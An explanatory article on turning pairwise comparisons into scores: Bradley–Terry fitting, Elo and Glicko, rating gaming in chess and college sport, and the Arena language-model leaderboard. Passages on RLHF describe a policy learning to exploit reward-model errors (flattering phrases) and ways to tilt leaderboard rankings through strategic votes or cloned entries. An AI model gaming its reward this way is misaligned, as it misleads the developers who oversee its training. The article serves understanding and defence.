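# Turning pairwise comparisons into reward scores that resist gaming

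## How pairwise judgements are turned into scores

A pairwise comparison is a judgement of which of two items is better. The items can be chess players, wines, school essays, or a language model's answers to the same question. Since the 1920s, statisticians have developed methods that convert many such judgements into one number per item. Developers of language models now rely on these methods in training.

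People use comparisons when direct marks are unreliable or do not exist. In chess, the only evidence of a player's strength is the games. When judges can give marks, each uses a private scale. One teacher's 7 is another's 5, and the same teacher may be stricter at the end of a long pile. A comparison needs no scale because the same judge sees both items together. It is also less work than a full ranking, which is why surveys often ask about only two items at a time, according to Yamasaki's *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (2026). But a single judgement shows only which item the judge prefers, not by how much, so the size of the difference has to be worked out from how often repeated judgements disagree. If judges prefer A to B 51 times in 100, the two are close, while 95 times in 100 means they are far apart.

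Reinforcement learning from human feedback uses comparisons between answers to train a language model. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks the better one. Developers use many thousands of these choices to train a reward model, a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, so that preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The language model being trained, called the policy, then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that scored well. No judge reads most of these new answers. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy can learn to produce that kind.

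### The Bradley–Terry model

Most of these methods share one formula. Give every item i a positive number pᵢ, its strength. The chance that i beats j is then

P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

so an item of strength 4 beats an item of strength 1 in four comparisons out of five. The same formula has a second form. Let the score sᵢ be the logarithm of pᵢ. Then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

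which is the logistic function of the difference between the scores, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half where the scores are equal. Strengths are handier for calculation on paper. Scores suit a neural network better, since they can take any value, positive or negative. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the model in the 1920s as a way to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, which is why it bears their names.

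Only the ratios of strengths matter, because doubling every strength leaves every probability unchanged, so the scale has to be fixed by convention. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the geometric mean of the strengths to 1, which makes an item's strength equal to its odds of beating an average item.

The model's central assumption is that odds multiply, so if A is a 2:1 favourite over B, and B is a 2:1 favourite over C, then A is a 4:1 favourite over C. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, derive the formula from this rule, which is one of more than twenty starting points they collect. The rule makes it possible to predict results for pairs that nobody has compared, but it can be wrong. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, n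 items have n(n − 1)/2 separate pairwise probabilities, while the model has only n − 1 free numbers to describe them. For 100 items, that means 99 numbers for 4,950 probabilities. The standard example of failure is rock–paper–scissors. Each of its three pairings has a certain winner, yet after equal numbers of each pairing the best-fitting strengths are all the same, and the model gives each side a 50% chance of winning.

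The American psychologist L. L. Thurstone had derived a closely related model from a theory of perception in 1927. He assumed that each look at an item produces an impression that varies randomly around the item's true value, and that the judge reports whichever impression is larger. If the variation follows the normal bell curve, the chance of preferring i is the cumulative normal curve applied to the score difference. If it follows the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve from the statistics of extreme values, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. Hamilton and colleagues report that the two fits are usually very similar in practice. They differ in the tails, where the normal curve approaches 0 and 1 much faster, which matters for surprising results. Yamasaki avoids choosing between them by estimating the shape of the curve from the data along with the scores.

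Small changes to the formula can account for ties and the order of presentation. The simplest way to handle a tie is to count it as half a win for each side. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, note that this breaks the model's probability assumptions but can work well if one wants only the strengths. Order matters in taste tests, where people may favour the sample they try first. Analysts can correct for this by multiplying the strength of whichever item comes first by a common factor, which they estimate along with the strengths. Such a correction removes only a bias that the judges share and the analyst has thought of, so other biases still affect the scores.

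### Fitting the strengths

In practice the strengths are unknown and the results are known, so the formula has to run backwards. The usual choice is the maximum-likelihood fit: the strengths under which the observed results are most probable. Write wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the separate results, and its logarithm is

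log L = Σ wᵢⱼ [log pᵢ − log(pᵢ + pⱼ)]

with the sum running over all pairs in both orders. Now let Wᵢ be the total wins of item i, and nᵢⱼ the number of comparisons between i and j, whoever won. At the maximum, the derivative with respect to each pᵢ is zero:

Wᵢ / pᵢ − Σⱼ nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ) = 0

Multiplying by pᵢ gives a condition that is easy to read:

Wᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The right-hand side is the number of wins that the model predicts for item i, so in the fitted model every item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Solving for the pᵢ that stands outside the sum gives

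pᵢ = Wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

This equation does not give pᵢ directly, because pᵢ appears on both sides. Zermelo's method, from his 1929 paper, is to guess the strengths, use the guesses to compute the right-hand side, take the results as the new strengths, and repeat. An item's new strength is its number of wins divided by a sum over its opponents, where each term is the number of games the two items played divided by their combined strength. More wins raise the new strength, and so do stronger opponents, because a larger pⱼ makes its term in the sum smaller.

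L. R. Ford proved in 1957 that repeating Zermelo's update converges to the maximum-likelihood strengths, under a condition given below. *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models* (Hunter, 2004) gave an explanation that also applies to many related models. The term −log(pᵢ + pⱼ) makes the log-likelihood hard to maximize because it ties the items together. Hunter replaces this term with a straight line that touches it at the current strengths and lies below it everywhere else. The resulting function separates into one simple function per item, each of which peaks at Zermelo's new value. The true log-likelihood equals this replacement at the current strengths and is never below it, so any step that raises the replacement also raises the log-likelihood. As a function of the scores, the log-likelihood has a single peak, so the updates converge to it from any starting point.

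A small example shows the procedure at work. A beats B in 2 of 3 comparisons, B beats C in 2 of 3, and A beats C in 4 of 5. The totals are 6 wins for A, 3 for B and 2 for C. Start with all strengths at 1. The first new value for A is 6 / (3/2 + 5/2) = 1.5. For B it is 3 / (3/2 + 3/2) = 1, and for C it is 2 / (3/2 + 5/2) = 0.5. The next pass uses these three numbers on the right-hand side, and so on:

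| Pass | A | B | C | Ratio A : B : C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 : 1 : 1 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 3 : 2 : 1 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 0.94 | 0.44 | 3.65 : 2.11 : 1 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 3.83 : 2.06 : 1 |
| Limit (rescaled to sum to 3) | 1.71 | 0.86 | 0.43 | 4 : 2 : 1 |

With strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the model predicts that A beats B two times in three, B beats C two times in three, and A beats C four times in five. These predictions match the record exactly. Real records can rarely be matched exactly, so the fitted strengths are usually a compromise between the observed win rates.

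The strengths alone do not show how much of a compromise they are. The update formula uses each item's total wins and the list of who met whom, but not which opponents an item beat. Hamilton and colleagues show that this property, in which total wins carry all the information about the strengths, is enough to single out the Bradley–Terry model. If one result in each pair of the example is reversed, B beats A in 2 of 3, C beats B in 2 of 3, and A beats C in all 5. The totals are still 6, 3 and 2, so the fitted strengths are still 4:2:1, even though the item with the lower strength has now won two of the three pairings. Checking whether the scores describe the judgements therefore requires comparing predictions with results, pair by pair.

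Zermelo's method is reliable but can be slow. Newman rearranged the same condition into a different update:

pᵢ = Σⱼ [wᵢⱼ pⱼ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)] / Σⱼ [wⱼᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)]

Newman's rule puts wins in the numerator and losses in the denominator, and counts each win in proportion to the chance that the opponent would have won. It reaches the same scores as Zermelo's rule, usually in far fewer passes. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, it needed 12 passes on average, compared with about 1,270 for Zermelo's. The gains were smaller on real data, where the count fell from 49 to 15 for a season of American football plays. In the three-item example, two passes of Newman's rule already give scores in the ratio 4.04 : 1.98 : 1.

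Newman's method updates the strengths one at a time and uses each new value immediately. Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, prove that its speed depends on this, and that updating all strengths at once may never converge. For example, if A has beaten B in 2 of 3 comparisons, the rule sets A to twice B and B to half of A. Applied in turn, these updates give the correct ratio of 2 after one step, but applied simultaneously from equal strengths, they make the ratio alternate between 4 and 1 forever. Zermelo's slower rule doesn't have this problem, and the figures in the table come from simultaneous updates.

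### When no finite fit exists

If A had won all of its comparisons, the fitted model would have to predict the same number of wins. That requires a probability of 1 in each comparison, which no finite strength gives. Raising A's strength always makes its record more probable, so the estimate grows without limit. For the same reason, the estimated strength of an item that has lost every comparison shrinks to zero.

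A second problem arises when the comparison graph, in which items are points and comparisons are the lines between them, splits into two groups with no line connecting them. Strengths may be well defined within each group, but the data provide no way to place one group relative to the other. Ford's condition rules out both problems. It requires that, however the items are divided into two groups, some item in each group has beaten some item in the other. Equivalently, a chain of wins leads from every item to every other.

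Chains of wins also show which comparisons can still be fitted when the condition fails. Butler and Whelan use them to sort pairs of items. If chains run in both directions between i and j, the fitted probability that i beats j lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a chain runs from i to j but none runs back, that probability is exactly 1. If no chain runs either way, any probability fits the data equally well. They advise checking this first, setting aside the games with fitted probabilities of 0 or 1, and fitting what remains. Many people discover the problem only when their program reaches its iteration limit without converging.

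The more common repair is to add information that the comparisons lack. One can subtract a penalty for large scores from the log-likelihood, for instance a multiple of the sum of their squares, or one can state a prior, meaning a distribution of plausible strengths before any results come in. These are largely two descriptions of the same operation. Newman's prior is a natural one. Before any evidence, treat every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely for an item's chance of beating an average opponent. In terms of strength, this assumption multiplies the likelihood by

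pᵢ / (pᵢ + 1)² = [pᵢ / (pᵢ + 1)] × [1 / (pᵢ + 1)]

which is the probability of one win and one loss against an opponent of strength 1. The prior therefore has the same effect as giving every item two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. No record is perfect any longer, and chains of wins connect everything through the imaginary opponent. An item with k wins and no losses against average opposition gets a strength of k + 1: odds of 2:1 after one win and 10:1 after nine. A short perfect record thus earns modest credit, and a long one earns more.

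The repair distorts the scores. In the three-item example, adding six imaginary games to the eleven real ones pulls the ratio from 4:2:1 to about 3.2:1.8:1, closer to equality. With thousands of comparisons per item, the pull would be negligible. A weaker prior distorts less, but *Convergence Rates of Gradient Descent and MM Algorithms for Bradley-Terry Models* (Vojnovic, Yun and Zhou, 2020) shows that fitting can become arbitrarily slow as the prior weakens. Disconnected groups are a more serious problem. The prior gives both groups finite scores, but their position relative to each other comes entirely from the assumption that each group is centred on the same average. If one group consists of masters and the other of beginners, the best beginner may receive the same score as the best master, and nothing in the scores would show that there is no evidence for this.

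Data for reward models are an extreme case of this. Judges compare answers to the same prompt, so the comparison graph breaks into at least one separate piece per prompt. Fang and colleagues list HH-RLHF, a public collection of judgements about helpful and harmless answers, at 160,000 comparisons among 320,000 answers. A typical answer therefore appears in only one comparison, nearly every winner is undefeated, and nearly every pair is disconnected from the rest. A separate strength for each answer would be meaningless. Reward models avoid this problem by keeping the logistic formula but using one shared network to compute each score from the text of the prompt and the answer. Training adjusts the network's parameters instead of the individual scores, so judgements about one answer also affect the scores of similar answers, including answers that no judge has seen.

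### Perfect records, blowouts and upsets

Many rating methods reduce the influence of extreme results, but "extreme" can describe three different situations, and a fix for one can be useless or harmful in another.

An item that has won every comparison has no loss to limit how high its score can go, even if each win was quite ordinary. A prior or penalty of the kind just described fixes this.

The plain Bradley–Terry model doesn't use margins of victory, so a large win counts the same as a narrow one. Margins can be added when they are available, as with football scores or judges who may answer "much better" as well as "better", and they do carry information about strength. But if every extra point counts in full, a strong team can gain more from beating a weak team by a large margin than from narrowly beating a rival. Designers who use margins therefore often cap them or make each further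 point count for less.

An upset is a single comparison whose result strongly contradicts the fitted scores. When i beats j under the logistic curve, the log-likelihood pulls the score of i up by 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that win, and pulls j down by the same amount. The Elo rating in chess moves both players in proportion to this quantity after every game. If the model gives the favourite a 99% chance, an expected win has a pull of 0.01 and an upset has a pull of 0.99, so one upset weighs as much as 99 expected wins. This pull can never exceed 1, but under Thurstone's normal curve it keeps growing with the gap between the scores, so a single mistaken entry can do more damage. Robust losses are training objectives that further limit how far any one comparison can move the scores, by capping or shrinking the influence of upsets.

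Whether to down-weight an upset depends on its cause. An upset can happen because a judge clicked the wrong button or because the existing scores badly underrate an item, and in the second case it is the most valuable result in the data. Down-weighting upsets limits the effect of judges' mistakes, but it also makes errors in the existing scores harder to correct. The other two situations are less ambiguous, since enough evidence can override a prior and a capped margin still counts as a win.

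### Noise, manipulation and optimisation

These scores can be wrong for several unrelated reasons, of which random noise is the mildest. Judges misread, hesitate or guess, and their errors are independent. The Bradley–Terry model assumes this noise and depends on it, because without some disagreement it could not distinguish a small difference from a large one. More data reduces the error. If one item in a pair wins two times in three, the gap between the scores is log 2, or 0.69. After three comparisons the standard error of that gap, its typical sampling error, is roughly 1.2, which is larger than the gap, so the 4:2:1 ratio in the example would deserve little confidence as a measurement. After 300 comparisons the standard error is about 0.12.

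In deliberate manipulation, someone chooses the errors. Suppose item A has won 80 of 100 honest comparisons with item C. If 100 careless judges then vote by coin toss, the tally becomes about 130 to 70. The estimated gap shrinks, but A stays ahead, and more coin tosses would not be expected to reverse the order. If the 100 added judges all vote for C instead, the tally becomes 80 to 120 and C leads. The fit treats these votes like honest ones because it assumes that results are independent draws from the model. Collecting more comparisons from the same people makes the wrong answer more precise. Manipulators can also distort the scores without lying. Fang and colleagues note that the usual analysis also assumes that the choice of pairs is independent of the items' strengths, and anyone who can decide which comparisons take place can exploit that assumption.

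Using a score to select answers or train a policy optimises against that score, even if every judge is honest and nobody intends to game it. Suppose a thousand answers are equally good, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one unit. The errors average out to about zero, but the highest-scoring answer is overrated by about 3.2 units on average, because it is the one with the largest error. Training a policy is a similar search over far more than a thousand answers, and the policy also learns to produce more of whatever scored highest. Training therefore finds and reinforces errors that would be harmless in a ranking. Gaming means raising a score without raising the quality it is meant to measure, so it includes a policy happening to find a flattering phrase as well as someone bribing a judge.

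The repairs in this section work much better against some of these threats than others. A prior keeps a few lucky or planted wins from producing an enormous score, but does nothing against planted wins in bulk. Down-weighting upsets helps against scattered errors, and against false votes so long as they are a minority and contradict scores that are otherwise well supported. Neither repair helps much with a policy in training, because the answer that exploits the score is typically new and has no past comparisons to adjust. Its fault stays hidden until a judge compares it with another answer.

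## Chess and college football ratings

The fits described so far use the whole record of comparisons at once. Chess federations instead keep a rating for each player and adjust it as results come in. College sports in the United States have used related ratings to help decide which teams play for a championship. In both, players and coaches have known roughly how the ratings work and have had reasons to want higher ones.

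### Elo's update

Arpad Elo, a physics professor and chess master, devised the standard method, and the US Chess Federation adopted it in 1960. Let D be a player's rating minus the opponent's. Counting a win as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0, the player's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on another scale, where a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength. After the game, with S for the actual score,

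new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

where K sets how far one game can move the rating. At a 400-point gap the favourite's expected score is 10/11, or about 0.91. With K = 20, a win therefore adds about 1.8 points, a draw costs 8.2 and a defeat costs 18.2. If both players have the same K, the opponent's rating moves by the same amount the other way. Ten wins and one defeat leave the favourite roughly where they started. The maximum-likelihood fit has the same balance between actual and predicted results, but Elo's rule approaches it one step at a time and never goes back over old games.

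With a large K, ratings respond quickly to real improvement but also to luck. FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, sets K at 40 for new players, 20 for most others, and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. An older page of its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, estimates that a rating turns over in about 75 games at K = 10 and about 30 at K = 25. FIDE takes expected scores from a printed table, which the formula above closely approximates. The table follows a normal curve, so a 400-point gap gives 0.92 instead of the formula's 0.91. This small difference matters more at the larger gaps discussed below.

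Elo doesn't record how certain a rating is. A player with 1500 points after six games looks identical to one with 1500 after six hundred. The statistician Mark Glickman introduced Glicko in 1995 to fix this. It gives each player a second number, the rating deviation, which *Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) compares to a confidence interval. The deviation shrinks as a player completes more games and grows during long absences. It replaces K in determining how far a rating moves after a game. A newcomer starts with a deviation of 350 and gains about 175 points for beating an equally rated opponent whose rating is firmly established. A player with a deviation of 50 would gain about 7 from the same win, and only about 5 if the opponent were a newcomer, because beating someone of unknown strength is weaker evidence.

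The deviation shrinks whether the player wins or loses, and whether or not the games are honest. It measures how much evidence there is, assuming the evidence is good.

### A rating earned in prison

Claude Bloodgood was serving a life sentence in Virginia for murdering his mother when his chess rating became one of the highest in the United States. The South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported that the US Chess Federation ranked him second in the country in 1996. A post on the federation's forum, *Killer Bloodgood*, uses the federation's records to trace his rating, though it isn't an official finding. His rating was 1873 in 1977. He reappeared on the 1993 list at 2386, with no recorded games in between, and reached 2712 by the end of 1996, which made him eligible for the US Championship. Over about five years from early 1994, he played 3,174 rated games in 699 prison tournaments,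 around twelve games a week.

One of Bloodgood's accusers, in the synopsis that Blackwell's prints for *The Tactical Grob* (2007), described a widely held belief about how he inflated his rating. When a new player entered the prison, Bloodgood and the others were said to lose to him on purpose to give him a high rating, so that whoever then beat him would gain a lot of points.

FIDE's present rules for new players differ from the ones the US federation used then, but they show how the scheme could work. Suppose a beginner plays five inmates rated 1800, all of whom lose deliberately. FIDE adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800, much like the imaginary win and loss in Newman's prior. The beginner's score becomes 6 out of 7, which the table converts into 309 points above the average opponent, for a first rating of 2109. The imaginary draws reduce the effect of the planted record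 but don't prevent it. The five losers keep their ratings, because a rated player's rating changes only after games against other rated players. A local champion rated about 2109 can now gain about 10 points, at K = 20, from each win over the beginner.

The accusation rests on what people believed was happening, but the rating would have been hard to interpret even if every inmate had played to win. The prison was a disconnected group, so its games could show that Bloodgood was far better than the other inmates, but not how good they were. Thousands more games in the prison would not have changed that. Glicko would have given each newcomer's rating a large deviation at first, but it would have given Bloodgood's a very small one.

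### The 400-point rule

Hikaru Nakamura, ranked second in the world in 2025, gained rating points without accomplices. To qualify by rating for the Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger, he had to complete 40 games at slow time controls. He played the games he still needed in minor American events. In September he won all 11 of his games against players rated no higher than 2250 and gained nine points, according to *October 2025 FIDE Ratings* (2025), on Chess.com.

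The points came from a rule that treated any rating gap above 400 as exactly 400. For any gap of 400 or more, FIDE's table therefore gave the favourite an expected score of 0.92. At Nakamura's K of 10, a win was worth 10 × (1 − 0.92) = 0.8 points, and eleven wins earned 8.8. A draw lost the favourite 4.2 points, so a favourite could draw one game in every seven, win the rest, and still gain slightly.

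Whether this inflated ratings on average depends on how much the favourite actually scores. Friedel (2025), in *Why FIDE dropped the 400 point rule*, quotes figures from Jeff Sonas, a statistician who has advised FIDE. In 199 games between January 2022 and April 2023, players rated 2600 to 2799 scored 96.5% against opponents rated below 2000, while the rule assumed 92%. The difference gave the stronger player about 0.45 rating points per game for performing as usual.

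On 1 October 2025, FIDE removed the cap for the roughly 70 players rated 2650 and above. *FIDE Scraps 400-Point Rule For 2650+ Players, 'Triggered By Nakamura'* (2025) reports that FIDE's chief executive, Emil Sutovsky, announced the change with the words "No more farming" and confirmed that Nakamura had triggered it. In a post that the Hindustan Times reproduced in *Triggered by Nakamura's desperate attempt, what does FIDE's rating system change mean* (2025), Sutovsky also said that at least five other players of that level had regularly entered events full of much weaker opponents, with rating gaps of 700 points and more. Nakamura wanted the games rather than the points, but his rating still rose without evidence of better chess.

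The new rule replaced one error with another. FIDE's table rounds the favourite's expected score up to 1.00 once the gap exceeds 735 points, so the favourite gains no rating points for winning. The next table applies four possible rules to a gap of 750 points, using K = 10 and Sonas's figure of 96.5% for the favourite's actual average score.

| Rule | Expected score | Win | Draw | Average change per game |
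|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap capped at 400 | 0.92 | +0.8 | −4.2 | +0.45 |
| Gap capped at 500 | 0.96 | +0.4 | −4.6 | +0.05 |
| Gap capped at 600 | 0.98 | +0.2 | −4.8 | −0.15 |
| Full gap | 1.00 | 0 | −5.0 | −0.35 |

Sonas suggested that a cap of 500 or 600 would match reality better. His main worry was the jump at 2650. Over 13 such games with a typical score, a player just below 2650 could expect to gain about five points, while a player just above it could expect to lose about five. The Polish grandmaster Bartłomiej Macieja also objected that Elo's formula underestimates the weaker player's chances at very large gaps, so elite players can expect to lose points in these games under the rule. TarjeiJS, in *FIDE Faces Backlash After Rule Changes, Accused Of 'Stealing' Rating Points*, reports that Sutovsky acknowledged FIDE had run no simulations and argued that they were unnecessary. Nakamura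 later scored 5½ out of 6 at a festival in Canada and lost 3.4 rating points, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). Under the old rule, he would have lost at most 0.2 points for the same score.

FIDE had already tried other repairs. From January 2022 to February 2024 it limited each player to one use of the cap per tournament, then removed the limit. In rapid and blitz chess, under its *Table of changes* (2024), FIDE does not rate a game if the players are 600 or more points apart and one is above 2600. This removes both the gain from beating a weak opponent and the risk of losing an unfair number of points for a draw, but it also ignores real results. The British grandmaster David Howell wanted FIDE to leave the ratings alone and require anyone seeking a Candidates place to have faced opponents of a minimum average strength. Nakamura took the rating place in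 the 2026 tournament, but FIDE eventually went further than Howell's proposal and abolished that place for the next cycle, as the Indian Express reports in *World Cup spots reduced, rating qualification scrapped*. Rating errors will matter less in that cycle because players cannot use their ratings to qualify for the tournament.

### Blowouts in college sport

FIDE's cap limited the gap between two ratings, whereas margin caps in team sports limit how much of a winning margin counts toward a rating. Elo's S leaves margins out. Rating methods that use score differences usually forecast unseen results better than versions of the same methods that use only wins and losses, but if every point counts, a coach with a safe lead has a reason to leave the best players on the field and keep scoring.

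Besides ignoring the margin, designers can cap it or replace a margin of m points with a logarithm such as log(1 + m):

| Winning margin | Ignored | Capped at 10 | Natural log of 1 + m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.69 |
| 7 | 1 | 7 | 2.08 |
| 21 | 1 | 10 | 3.09 |
| 42 | 1 | 10 | 3.76 |

A cap removes all reward for further scoring once a team reaches it, so a comfortable win and a rout count the same. The logarithm still counts a rout for more, which leaves a small reward for running up the score. In the table, the first 21 points of a 42-point win add 3.09, and the second 21 add 0.67.

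Simply multiplying Elo's rating change by the logarithm can also bias the ratings, because favourites tend to win by more than they lose by. For example, a correctly rated favourite might win three games in four, typically by 14 points, and lose the fourth by 7. Elo's plain rule would leave this team's rating unchanged on average. With the multiplier and K = 20, the team gains about 2.4 points per game, because its wins get a larger multiplier than its losses. The flaw resembles the one in the 400-point rule, and designers can correct it by shrinking the multiplier when the favourite wins.

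From 1998, the Bowl Championship Series (BCS) used a mixture of polls and computer ratings to choose the two college football teams that would play for the national title. In June 2002 it told its computer raters to stop using margins of victory. Rosenblatt (2002) reported in *BCS Makes a Few Tweaks to Its Formula* that the change was meant to stop teams running up the score to improve their standing. Two of the raters withdrew rather than comply.

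In the previous season, the four of eight computers that ignored margins ranked Oregon second or third, while the four that used them ranked it between sixth and eighth, even though they already discounted very large wins. Oregon had won about half a dozen games by less than a touchdown. Nebraska went to the title game, but Rosenblatt judged that Oregon would probably have gone instead if all the computers had ignored margins.

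Jeff Sagarin, one of the raters, objected to leaving out scores: "You're throwing away information." In the 2010 season, according to the Associated Press report *Throw Out The Scores?*, Auburn, which had won several close games, was first in his ratings without scores and 15th with them. Boise State was 13th without scores and fifth with them. It played in a weak conference, where an unbeaten record proves little, so large wins were its main way to show that it was better than its opponents. BCS officials accepted that they were losing information but said that sportsmanship mattered more. Kenneth Massey, another of the raters, defended leaving out scores on the grounds that a championship should match the teams that most deserve to play in it, and that winning is the aim of the game. On that view, the ratings that best predict results may not be the fairest way to choose the teams.

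The ban removed only part of the incentive, because poll voters still saw the scores. In 2010 the polls made up two-thirds of the standings, and the Oklahoma coach Bob Stoops admitted that he had tried to keep a defeat from looking worse to the voters. The BCS also had trouble checking that its raters complied. Eleven years after the ban, CBS Sports, in *Sagarin changes formula finally removes margin of victory*, compared a new column of Sagarin's ratings with the one he had been supplying and suspected that the old one had always used scores. Sagarin denied it. CBS Sports conceded that its evidence was anecdotal and that only the formulas could settle the matter, but most raters kept theirs private.

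In 2018 the NCAA, the main governing body of US college sport, introduced a ranking called the NET to help choose teams for its men's basketball tournament. According to the announcement on the site of the coaches' association, NABC, the ranking would count a winning margin only up to 10 points, so that teams would have no reason to run up the score in a game already decided. With the cap, this part of the formula treated a 40-point win the same as a 10-point one.

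The NET capped margin of victory, but it also included net efficiency, roughly the difference between points scored and conceded per possession, which had no cap. Ohio State topped the first list, helped by home wins over four weak teams by an average of 29.8 points, as Bleacher Report noted. The cap therefore removed little predictive information and little of the incentive to run up the score. In May 2020 the NCAA dropped the capped margin, along with two measures of winning percentage, and kept an efficiency figure adjusted for the opponent's strength. CBS Sports concluded in *The NCAA overhauls the NET ratings* that running up the score now mattered more than ever. In January 2026 Duke fell from third to seventh in the NET after winning two games by a combined 10 points, according to Fox Sports' *Men's College Basketball Top 10, Bubble Team NET Rankings*.

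### What protects a sporting result

Sports ratings have held up because results are hard to fake. The rules of chess determine whether a position is checkmate, and a touchdown is worth six points regardless of what anyone thinks of the team. A player who wants a better result has to change what happens in the game. When the result is a judge's opinion of two written answers, a competitor can also try to influence the judge.

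Opponents also make ratings harder to game, because under Elo's rule the points one player wins usually come from the other, who has reason to defend them. Nakamura's opponents were weak, but they were trying to beat him, and a single draw would have cancelled five of his wins. If the accusations against Bloodgood are true, his opponents had stopped trying to beat him, and the formula still raised his rating as if they had been.

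Time also limits how many easy wins a player can collect. When Nakamura played in Louisiana and Iowa, the regulations required at least two hours per side for 60 moves in any game involving a player rated 2400 or more. They also limited play to 12 hours a day, enough for three full-length games. After his September wins, Nakamura was 23 points behind Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-rated player. Closing that gap at 0.8 points a win would have taken 29 straight wins and up to 116 hours of play. A college football team has even less room to collect easy wins, since it plays about a dozen games in a regular season, while Bloodgood could play twelve a week for years.

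FIDE has since begun accepting shorter games for standard ratings, the Hindustan Times reports in *Shorter time controls to be eligible for standard ratings, norms*. Games can now give each player 60 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, or an hour and a half each over 60 moves, and FIDE limits such events to two rounds a day. The grandmaster Levon Aronian proposed a K of 5 or 6 for any game shorter than an hour and a half per player, so that quicker games would change ratings less.

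## Public leaderboards of language models

Arena is a website that ranks language models by public vote. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. Arena fits the Bradley–Terry model to the votes and publishes a score for each language model. In 2026 Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and a total of over 82 million votes.

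A high place on the leaderboard is worth money to companies, which use their ranks in marketing. Arena also sells detailed evaluations to the developers it ranks. Investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

Arena's scores use the chess rating scale. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (Kargi and Salinas, 2026) converts Bradley–Terry scores to this scale by multiplying them by 400/ln 10 (about 174) and adding a constant. A 400-point lead then means odds of 10:1, as in chess. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of votes, and a 10-point lead means winning 51.4%, a difference few users would notice.

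### Why Arena dropped Elo's update

At first, Arena updated its ratings vote by vote, as chess federations do. Elo's rule gives recent games more weight, which suits players who improve or decline. A released model normally stays the same, so the order of the votes carries no information about it, but that order still affects its Elo rating.

*Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect by simulating 1,000 votes between two models and recalculating the ratings with the same votes in different orders. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of the votes. When it won only slightly more than half, the two ratings kept crossing, and a single ordering could leave the worse model ahead. Averaging over 100 or more orderings removed most of the problem.

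The size of the effect follows from the update rule. Each vote moves both ratings, so the gap between the models changes by 2K(S − E). If earlier votes have made the gap too wide, E is too high, and later votes tend to narrow the gap again. When the ratings are nearly equal, E rises by about 0.00144 per rating point, so each new vote erases a fraction 2K × 0.00144 of earlier votes' contribution. With K = 16, that is 4.6%, so a vote loses half its influence after 15 more votes and nearly all of it after 100. The final gap therefore depends mostly on the last hundred votes or so and varies by roughly 50 points between orderings, whereas a true win rate of 51% corresponds to a gap of only 7 points.

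A smaller K makes ratings more stable but slower to adjust, as in chess. In one of Boubdir and colleagues' tests, A beat B 75% of the time and B beat C 51% of the time. Even averaged over 100 orderings, the ratings wrongly placed C above B with K = 1, but the average with K = 16 ranked all three correctly.

A Bradley–Terry fit avoids this choice. It counts all 1,000 votes equally, whatever their order, and the standard error of the gap is about 11 points. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) describes Arena's current method as such a fit, shown on Elo's scale and based on the assumption that models don't change. If a provider alters a model without renaming it, votes on the old version still count.

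### Total wins and the Borda count

The Borda count is a voting rule in which every voter ranks all the options. An option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. When every pair of models has been compared equally often, the Bradley–Terry model produces the same kind of ranking.

This follows from Zermelo's update. If each pair has met n times, the update becomes

pᵢ = Wᵢ / (n Σⱼ 1/(pᵢ + pⱼ))

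All strengths start equal, so the denominators are equal too, and the first pass ranks the models by total wins. On every later pass, a model with more wins has a higher strength than a model with fewer wins, and therefore a smaller denominator. Dividing its larger number of wins by a smaller denominator keeps it ahead, so the final ranking is also by total wins. If each voter had ranked every model, and each ranking were split into pairs, a model's total wins would be its Borda score.

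A ranking by total wins depends on more than how two models do against each other. Suppose A, B and C have met 100 times in each pairing. B beat A 51–49, A beat C 70–30, and B beat C 69–31. B leads by one win, and several kinds of change can put A in front:

| Change | A's wins | B's wins | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 119 | 120 | B |
| Two votes for B over C go to C instead | 119 | 118 | A |
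| Two exact copies of C join | 259 | 258 | A |
| 20 more votes per pair, on prompts that suit A | 145 | 142 | A |

If two votes between B and C switch to C, B loses two wins and A rises, even though no vote about A has changed. Voting theorists call this strategic voting when the voter preferred B to C.

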